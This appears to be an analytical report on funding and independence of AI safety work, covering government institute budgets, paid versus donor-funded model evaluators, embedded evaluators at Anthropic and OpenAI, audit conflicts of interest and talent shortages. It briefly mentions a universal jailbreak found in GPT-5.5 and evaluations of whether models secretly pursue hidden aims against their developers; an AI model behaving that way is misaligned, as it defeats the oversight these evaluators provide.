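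The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for the departments and agencies it covers in fiscal 2027, which began in October. In the opening summary, the committee presents AI research at NIST and two other science agencies as a way to make America more competitive, and urges every agency to reduce overheads. The statement only explains the bill, which provides no money until Congress passes it. On 30 November, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* still gave the centre's allocation as about $10 million a year.

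The table converts pounds to dollars at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million is $161 million.

| Annual budget | Amount | In US dollars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025/26 | £66m | $89m | Planned allocation |
| UK, 2026/27 | £60m | $81m | Planned allocation, before the extra £120m |
| UK, 2027/28 | £100m | $134m | Assumes that the extra £120m is spread over three years |
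| US, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | $10m | Appropriated |
| US, House bill | $20m | $20m | Proposed authorisation |
| US, Obernolte's amendment | $100m | $100m | Withdrawn |

The one-eighth ratio therefore matches the UK's £60 million without the new money. On the three-year assumption, the UK would spend 13 times as much as the US.

The US centre's small budget reflects Congress's priorities more than a lack of federal money, since even $100 million would be only 0.12% of the $81.06 billion in the Senate bill. Private donors already spend on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended a grant of $35 million a year for Redwood Research, a single non-profit, which is three and a half times the centre's allocation.

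Official figures for other institutes are older and harder to compare. The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up its AI Office in May 2024, but that count includes people who promote AI or write rules rather than test models. Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, about US$7 million a year. In late 2025 Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own institute. The US centre's budget is much closer to Canada's than to the UK's, although most of the leading frontier developers are American.

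### From a budget to a test

Staff are the first large cost. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including pension and office, and a body spends half its budget on staff, the US centre could employ 20 people and AISI about 160. If both had to double their pay to compete with AI companies, those numbers would fall to 10 and about 80.

A group of ten would struggle to cover even one subject properly. In a 2026 job advertisement, AISI describes a chemical and biological team made up of machine learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and biosecurity experts. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a dangerous virus, but probably can't build the software that runs the test. Testing for cyberattacks or loss of control needs different specialists.

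Governments can't offer shares in a fast-growing company, so they recruit partly by offering influence. AISI advertises itself as "the best place to shape both AI development and government action". That offer is less attractive at an institute with no permanent director and no say in major decisions. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the US centre can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment as well. Once the centre reached the cap, it could spend extra money on compute but couldn't hire more of these experts to use it.

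The cost of compute depends on how rare a failure the testers want to find. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in 1% of runs. At a hypothetical price of $100 a run, that costs $30,000, and checking for 50 such kinds of failure costs $1.5 million for each model. If the failures happen in only 0.1% of runs, testers need about 3,000 runs for each kind, and the total rises to $15 million, which is more than the US centre's whole allocation. A body with little money can still test a model, but it will tend to miss rare failures, which will happen many times in a model with millions of users.

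Testers also have to study the results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent booked the correct flight, but an agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way. Examining every step takes far more staff time, or more software to review the steps.

Secure facilities cost a small institute as much as a large one. An evaluator may need protected computers to hold dangerous results or a developer's unreleased model. If a secure site cost $3 million a year (another invented figure), it would take 30% of the US centre's allocation but less than 4% of AISI's. The US centre can share some of this cost because its 2025 mandate limits it to leading unclassified evaluations and directs it to work with the defence department and the intelligence agencies,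 according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

Testers also need access to the models, and the US and British governments rely largely on developers' cooperation to get it. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* describes early agreements that let the US institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and the 2025 mandate directs the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers. In Britain, the prime minister has asked companies to be transparent. The EU's AI Office has a stronger position because EU law lets it demand access to models.

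The scarcest of these inputs limits what an institute can do. Suppose its staff could run 40 tests on a new model before release and its compute budget would cover 60, but the developer gives it access for only enough time to run 10. The institute could run only 10 even if its budget doubled. More money would help if the developer extended access by a month.

### Is the US problem money or authority?

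The US centre has struggled to keep a director. Its first, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. The government hired Collin Burns to run it in April 2026, but he was out within a week. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports suggesting that the administration forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months for reasons the administration did not disclose. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also served as the centre's acting director.

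The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Lack of money does not explain this well, because the centre had already published assessments of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same allocation, and putting a finished report on a website costs almost nothing. Staff departures might explain it better, if nobody was left to finish or approve the reports. An instruction not to publish might also explain it, though the Associated Press does not report one and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

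Other decisions suggest that the centre lacks authority. NDTV notes that the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although its parent department took part. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the restrictions. The US government can evidently act forcefully against a developer, but officials above the centre hold that power.

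In October CNA carried a report from *The Information* that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

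Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Supporters reply that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both have a point. Independence does an agency little good if the president's advisers ignore it, but with informal reporting lines, outsiders can't tell who decided what the centre tests or publishes.

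AISI is not formally distant from politics either, as it is part of a government department that answers to ministers, but it differs in what it has been able to make public. For example, it publishes comparisons of open and closed models' cyber abilities, and in late November the prime minister asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. A future government could keep such letters private without changing AISI's legal status.

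The US centre lacks both money and authority, and the lack of authority looks more urgent. With ten times the budget but the same restrictions, it could run more tests but not publish the results. Developers could still use them to fix faults, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but outsiders would gain no assurance. Once the centre can keep a director and publish its findings, its $10 million budget will quickly become the main constraint.

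OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and techUK lobbied for the increase in AISI's budget. Developers may value a competent government tester because its findings influence customers, or because they hope voluntary testing will make stricter rules less likely. Their support suggests that they don't expect the spending to cause them much trouble, but it isn't a reason to reject the spending.

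### When companies support public programmes

Companies also contribute directly to public programmes. AISI leads the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research outside the institute. In February 2026, DSIT announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the project had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it, as do charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. Its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

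OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution is about a fifth of the project's money and equals 9% of AISI's annual budget before the October increase. If OpenAI withdrew, some researchers might lose grants, but AISI could continue to pay its testers. But AISI evaluates OpenAI's models while running a fund that OpenAI helps to pay for, so an official who wants OpenAI to contribute again has a small reason to avoid annoying it. AISI's need for access to unreleased models gives the company far more influence than its contribution does.

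DSIT names the funders and the seven members of the advisory board, so readers can look for conflicts of interest. One member works at Google DeepMind, which has a research agreement with AISI. DSIT doesn't explain in the announcement whether board members choose grants, whether they must stand aside from decisions affecting their employer, or whether funders can influence the choice of projects. It could publish rules on these points at no cost.

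The other large contributions are in kind. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers compute worth $50 million a year for five years, provided through UK cloud companies, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. The named beneficiaries are an Oxford-led laboratory, a project led by University College London, and Imperial College London, so the $250 million shouldn't be counted as part of AISI's budget.

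Donated compute could help university researchers more than a moderate cash grant. Many can find a student to run an experiment on a large model but can't get the chips to run it on. Obernolte worries that advanced research will otherwise happen only in private at large companies. Governments can also provide compute themselves. The House science committee voted 29–0 to put a shared national AI research facility into law, and Britain plans a twentyfold expansion of its own. Public compute costs taxpayers more than donated compute, but researchers can use it without worrying about offending a donor.

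The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline of Paul's *UK to build £300m AI 'biosecurity lab' to defend against future pandemics* combines the two sums. However, TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a 'world first'* reports that the laboratory can spend the credits only on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

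The £200 million is also a maximum, and the gift could cost the companies and save the laboratory much less. Suppose the laboratory uses half the credits, which would have cost it £100 million at the companies' normal prices. If running the models costs the companies 40% of the price they charge, the gift costs them £40 million. If the laboratory would otherwise have spent only £30 million of its own money on these models, the credits save it £30 million in cash, and it also gets whatever benefit comes from the additional use.

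The stated value of Nvidia's compute is similarly uncertain. If the company valued a chip at $4 an hour and researchers could rent it elsewhere for $2.50, its $50 million a year would replace only about $31 million of spending. If prices fell over the five years, a promise fixed in dollars would give researchers more computing each year, while one fixed in hours would cost Nvidia less to keep. The gift may also help Nvidia's business, because researchers who build their tools on its chips are more likely to want those chips later.

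Model credits threaten independence more than compute does, because the donor can see how its models perform and may be able to switch off access. A laboratory that builds its disease surveillance around two companies' models would find it expensive to switch to others, especially once the credits run out. TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* reported in October that nobody had announced the terms of the credits. Good terms would fix the expiry date and the price per use, stop the companies from withdrawing credits over unwelcome findings, and let the laboratory publish without their approval.

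Most of the laboratory's planned work is also outside the usual meaning of AI safety. It will use AI to detect and track biological threats, including natural ones. That could save many lives, and it would reduce the damage if someone used an AI system to help make a pathogen, but it doesn't test whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models give dangerous help. AISI's chemical and biological team does test those companies' models, so a total for public spending on AI safety should include that testing and leave out the credits and most of the £100 million.

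## Who pays evaluators and auditors, and does that weaken their scrutiny?

Taxpayers pay government testers' salaries regardless of what the testers find. Evaluators outside government need other funding, and the company they test is often the most willing to pay. Some refuse developers' fees and rely on donations. Others charge developers for their work, sell products alongside it or raise money from investors.

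### Evaluators that decline company fees

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, is funded by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it declines donations from people who work at frontier developers. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an earlier account by METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, describes a looser policy that allowed donations from developers' staff if they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of METR's funding.

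METR has attracted substantial funding despite refusing this money. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main workstreams in 2026. By August it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times the annual allocation of the US government's centre.

Developers still support METR in kind, by giving it large amounts of free tokens (credit for running their models) that it uses for its own research as well as for evaluations. METR also accepts grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and Tallinn, who helps to fund those grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. This ties METR to Anthropic much less than a fee would, because Anthropic can't cut off Tallinn's donations if it dislikes a report.

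Anthropic could, however, cut off access to its models. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 evaluations, reviews and investigations, 19 of which METR carried out in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

Developers can attach conditions to access even when they don't pay the evaluator. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), which is funded by donors, received a version of the model without its usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for what it published.

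METR negotiated better terms for a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. But each could withdraw without an announcement and could remove confidential details about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.

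In the same report, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with developers affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It objected to relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its findings, and leaving out a poorly supported claim is ordinary good practice, but a customer or regulator would want to compare the companies.

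### Evaluators with customers

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems pursue hidden aims, has moved from donations towards commercial income. It began with philanthropic support, including $2,178,700 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. The UK's AI Security Institute later contracted Apollo to develop tests for deception. At the end of 2024, Apollo was still looking for long-term donors who would give millions every year, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

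In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Customers give Apollo an alternative to relying on a handful of donors, but they create a conflict of interest. A company that sells monitoring might go easy on a developer that could become a customer, or might exaggerate a danger that its own product addresses. Apollo has published norms on such conflicts and added governance rules to protect its mission, but Apollo wrote and enforces both.

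Irregular, a security company known until 2025 as Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the company had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Investors expect growth, but there are few frontier developers to sell to. An assessor with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left.

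In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company, apparently OpenAI, says it paid some private consultants but never made payment conditional on their findings. This rules out the crudest form of influence, but the company can still influence consultants through the next contract, which it can award to someone else without giving a reason.

A developer can even buy all or part of an evaluator. In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* explains that developers could have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government. Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, reportedly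 turned down an acquisition offer. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded, promotes auditing and studies how to do it but doesn't audit companies itself. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that the institute's donors included current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. METR now refuses donations from this source. AVERI doesn't need to win audit contracts, but it has a stake in persuading people that audits are worth having.

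Public testing avoids fees, but it doesn't guarantee testers enough access or time. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards and relied on other outside testers to confirm that the final version blocked serious cyber jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test that version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that it worked.

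### Why a client may get the verdict it wants

Suppose a developer pays an assessor $1 million a year and would normally renew the contract for another five years. The assessor finds a serious fault. If reporting it raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, reporting costs the assessor an expected $1.5 million in fees.

Silence has a cost too, since someone may later discover that the assessor missed or hid the fault. If the chance of discovery is 2% and a scandal would cost the assessor $20 million in other business, silence costs an expected $0.4 million. In general, an assessor has a financial reason to keep quiet when

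*qV* > *dR*,

where *q* is the increase in the chance of losing the client, *V* is the value of that client's future contracts, *d* is the chance of discovery, and *R* is the value of the assessor's reputation.

Few assessors would make this calculation openly. The pressure is more likely to affect small decisions, such as whether to spend another week on a suspicious result or whether to call a fault "serious" or "notable". Two changes might help. In the formula, *q* falls to zero if the client doesn't choose the assessor, and *d* rises if someone else repeats a sample of the tests. At a 10% chance of discovery, silence in the example would cost $2 million, so honesty would be the better business decision.

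Clients can also shop around for a lenient assessor. If each of five assessors has a 20% chance of being lenient, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is lenient is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A developer that interviews all five may therefore find a lenient one without asking anyone to lie.

An assessor's work is also hard to judge, which adds to the problem. If one firm offers to test a model in two weeks for $100,000 and another in twelve weeks for $600,000, both might report that they found no serious danger, and most readers couldn't tell which had looked harder. A client that only wants a report to show to others will buy the cheaper one. Short contracts also give the careful firm less reason to build expensive tools, because it may not have the client next year.

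A developer that wants to find and fix faults will pay for a tester who finds more of them, as companies already do in much of their security testing. The conflict of interest is most serious when customers, courts or regulators will rely on the result.

### Evidence from factories, garages and bond markets

The strongest evidence on whether payment affects auditors' scrutiny comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

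Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to keep the existing system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so differences in honesty between firms don't explain the result. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

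The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change had the most effect. It also concerned chimney emissions, which are fairly easy to check because a second team with the right instrument can repeat the reading and compare it with a legal limit. AI evaluators lack both advantages. METR found that its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its own analytical choices, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree, and a repeat test would give weaker evidence that either had been lenient.

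Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluation because they involve judgement about rare disasters. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from the 1970s, when Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. In 1974 S&P also began charging issuers, and its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The rise occurred among the bonds where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those with higher fees. Comparing two ratings of the same bond rules out many other explanations, although the study isn't an experiment.

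When clients pay their assessors, more competition between assessors can weaken scrutiny further. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages seemed to use leniency to win business. The state limited the price of a test, so garages had fewer ways to compete. AI evaluators can compete on price, so they have less need to compete on leniency, although a lower price may mean shallower work.

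Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that where a third agency, Fitch, took market share from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute that competition caused this, and attribute the link to differences between industries that affected both Fitch's share and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn's study and the study of emissions tests are both observational, so neither is as convincing as the Gujarat experiment.

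Competition had the opposite effect when issuers did not pay the new competitor. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, followed S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate them too. S&P's ratings then became more responsive to changes in risk and more informative to investors. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation, which suffers if a rival without the same conflict of interest repeatedly identifies problems first.

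A donor-funded evaluator could put similar pressure on evaluators paid by developers if both examined the same claim about the same system. Developers currently have little reason to arrange this, because a second evaluation doubles the staff time and access they must provide and adds a second chance of an unfavourable result.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. In September, Apollo Research argued that such testing could not have prevented incidents such as the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pledged that month to admit some, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

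The companies then had to agree on terms. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, both had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Evaluators may need that information to judge whether a model is dangerous, so the conflict would exist even if everyone acted in good faith.

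Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

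Only METR has these rights so far. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access. That could be a reward for good work or equally for a gentle review, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

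OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and the evaluator Transluce on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI will pay Apollo and Goodfire. METR and Transluce will work without a fee but may accept compute or model credits.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. According to a summary of the pilot now on the web page of Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), six Apollo evaluators will spend four months examining training, testing and internal use to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.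 Apollo can explain how the removals weaken its conclusions.

Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly therefore has little reason to choose Apollo.

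Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face hack. He called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was abandoning.

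OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A short first trial is a reasonable way to find out which terms work. OpenAI's safety and security committee, which oversees these matters for the OpenAI Foundation's board, can read full reports and question the assessors directly. But the pilot falls well short of what Altman promised. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

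| Assessor and company | Who pays | Who sees the findings | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | The public, after redactions that METR can dispute | How much Anthropic will redact |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | The public after redactions; a board committee in full | How much evidence readers will see |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | How much Goodfire will publish |
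| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors, possibly with credits from OpenAI | The public after redactions; a board committee in full | The scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, possibly with credits from OpenAI | The public, except for results on internal-only models; a board committee in full | A longer study planned for 2027 |

The developer chose the assessor in every row of the table. For these projects, the rules on access and publication probably affect the quality of scrutiny more than the fee does. Neither company pays METR, but its job at OpenAI is narrower than it proposed and limited at first to one large training run, within which it can set its own priorities. OpenAI pays Apollo, but has accepted that Apollo may publish unfavourable conclusions.

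Goodfire's work is closest to ordinary consulting. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve training. That may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little assurance. OpenAI could reasonably pay for it as safety work without counting it as an independent check.

### When audits become an obligation

OpenAI also says the pilot supports its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" when it signed. The Associated Press reported in September that the six companies had also accepted an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Each company can presumably hire and pay its own auditor. What counts as independent and how much of an auditor's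 report the public will see are still unsettled.

The definition matters because a loose one would let a signatory count a contractor like Goodfire that helps its researchers debug their models. The signatory could then meet the commitment with work it would have bought anyway. Under a stricter definition that required an assessor to publish its conclusions and examine whether the company follows its own rules, nothing in OpenAI's first pilot would qualify.

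A law could instead offer developers a reward for passing an assessment. California's Senate Bill 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Developers would choose whether to seek certification and, if the state approved several bodies, which one to use.

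This design would make a lenient certifier more valuable to developers. If a certificate saved a developer an expected $50 million in lawsuits, the developer could pay far more than the cost of an honest audit to whichever certifier was most likely to grant one. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a careless certifier, but that threat would only work if the state had the staff to detect carelessness, and a poor certificate might look fine until something went wrong.

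Assembly Bill 1405, another Californian proposal from 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors, give people a way to report misconduct, and limit conflicts of interest. A register could put more of an auditor's reputation at stake. But clients could still choose and pay their auditors, so the pressure that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat could continue among registered firms.

New obligations would also increase demand faster than the field can train people. If each of the accord's six signatories wanted four teams of six embedded evaluators, they would need 144 people, a large part of the few hundred who Brundage and colleagues estimate work as evaluators full-time. New firms would enter to meet the demand. The garages in New York suggest that some might win their first clients through leniency, especially if buyers needed a certificate and didn't much care who signed it.

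The UK government is trying to increase the supply of AI assurance. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), DSIT estimated that 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance, including 84 that specialised in it, and that together the 524 generated £1.01 billion. These figures cover assurance for all kinds of AI, such as checks that a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly, so they don't show how many firms can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

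DSIT's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) identifies the difficulty of judging quality as one of the market's main problems. DSIT plans to bring together professional bodies and companies to write a voluntary code of ethics and set out the skills an assessor needs, as steps towards professional certification. The group would also work out what information clients should give their assessors. Buyers would still choose and pay their assessors, and a voluntary code wouldn't oblige buyers to publish what they learn. Certification could help an honest buyer avoid an incompetent assessor, but a buyer who wanted an easy verdict could still look for the most lenient certified assessor.

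## Is money the main limit on safety work?

New money produces safety work only when someone with the right skills, equipment and permission spends it. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, wrote when describing its expansion in September that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". It therefore doesn't think money is the main limit, at least at the salaries it is willing to fund.

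Suppose a field has a budget of $10 million and 50 qualified researchers who cost $200,000 each. Donors double the budget, but only ten more qualified people are available, so the number of qualified researchers can grow by only 20%. In the table, one unit of output is what a qualified researcher produces in a year. A less qualified recruit is assumed to produce half a unit and take up a tenth of an experienced colleague's time.

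| Use of the money | Researchers | Cost of each | Units of work | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new money | 50 | $200,000 | 50 | |
| Hire ten people and save $8 million | 60 | $200,000 | 60 | 20% |
| Hire ten people and raise everyone's pay | 60 | $333,000 | 60 | 20% |
| Hire ten qualified people and 40 others | 100 | $200,000 | 76 | 52% |

The field can spend only $2 million of the extra $10 million without raising pay or lowering standards. Higher pay isn't entirely wasted, because it may keep people from leaving and attract others later. Saving the money makes sense if more qualified people will be available next year, but not if dangerous systems arrive first.

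### Experienced researchers

AI safety has plenty of beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000–2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. These rates exaggerate how many people are turned away, since someone who applies to ten programmes lowers the rate at all ten, but there are clearly more applicants than places.

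Supervisors are harder to find than money. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organisations lack senior researchers to train junior ones. The organisations therefore hire very selectively, which keeps promising people out. MATS Research describes the findings as impressions, not a quantitative study, and it runs a training programme itself, but a simple calculation supports its conclusion. If 2,000 new fellows all found jobs and each senior researcher could supervise four of them, the field would need 500 supervisors.

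Good research judgement takes years to develop, much longer than the months needed to set up and complete a fellowship. Donors can get experienced people sooner by hiring them from AI companies, but this is expensive. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* roughly estimates annual pay at $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, $1 million for a typical researcher at a frontier developer, and over $30 million for a few stars. At $1 million each, the $566 million of grants counted for 2025 would pay for 566 researchers, with nothing left for compute. A lack of money therefore contributes to the talent shortage, because more people would be available if non-profits could match company pay.

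New research companies compete for the same people. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that 29 such companies were founded over two years and raised a combined $23 billion. That is more than nine times the bulletin's grants for 2025 and 2026 combined, including expected grants. Some of these companies say safety is their purpose. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has reportedly raised $8 billion. A safety researcher who joins it may still do safety work, but outsiders benefit less if the company keeps the results private. Only slightly more than half of the 29 companies have published any code.

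Resolution, the alignment group that received Coefficient's $160 million grant, pays well above non-profit and academic norms but doesn't match the shares that frontier developers offer. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on the group's success in hiring and its need for compute. Making part of the grant conditional is a sensible precaution against giving a new organisation more than it can use.

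Coefficient confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, but Resolution expects to need two years to reach 40–80 staff. It recruited its founders from Timaeus, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, where Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist. The institute can't easily replace such people on public-sector pay. In its launch post, Resolution admits that the field is short of experienced researchers for founding teams and that its own recruitment may worsen the shortage. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring.

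Growth at one organisation can therefore overstate growth in the field. If Resolution reached 60 staff by hiring 30 from other safety groups, and those groups replaced only half of them, the field would have gained 45 people instead of 60. Hiring them could still be worthwhile if they achieved more at Resolution than in their old jobs.

### People able to lead organisations

Someone also has to start the organisations that employ these researchers. Coefficient Giving reports in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it and other funders get no promising applications for most of the work they want done. The gaps include policy advice in neglected countries and software to protect AI models from theft.

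Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September, is a public call for founders. Coefficient is paying a bounty for successful referrals, using talent scouts, and approaching possible founders directly. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, the earliest-stage projects can get $200,000 to $2 million, and the largest can get more than $200 million. Lack of start-up money therefore shouldn't deter a strong founder whose idea Coefficient likes, though founders whose ideas it dislikes still have far fewer options.

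Many potential founders already do work that few others can do. Coefficient Giving thinks staff at frontier developers could often achieve more by starting their own projects. But a senior researcher who does so will spend much of the week on hiring, budgets and fundraising, which leaves less time for research and supervision. Anthropic's share sale may increase the supply of founders, since employees who have made money from their shares can more easily afford to leave.

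BlueDot Impact tries to find founders earlier in their careers. According to the bulletin, its five-day incubator offers up to $200,000 to people with a convincing plan. Its 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from others, an average of about $200,000 each. That can pay for a small team for some months, but raising it is weak evidence that they can run an organisation with a budget of $20 million.

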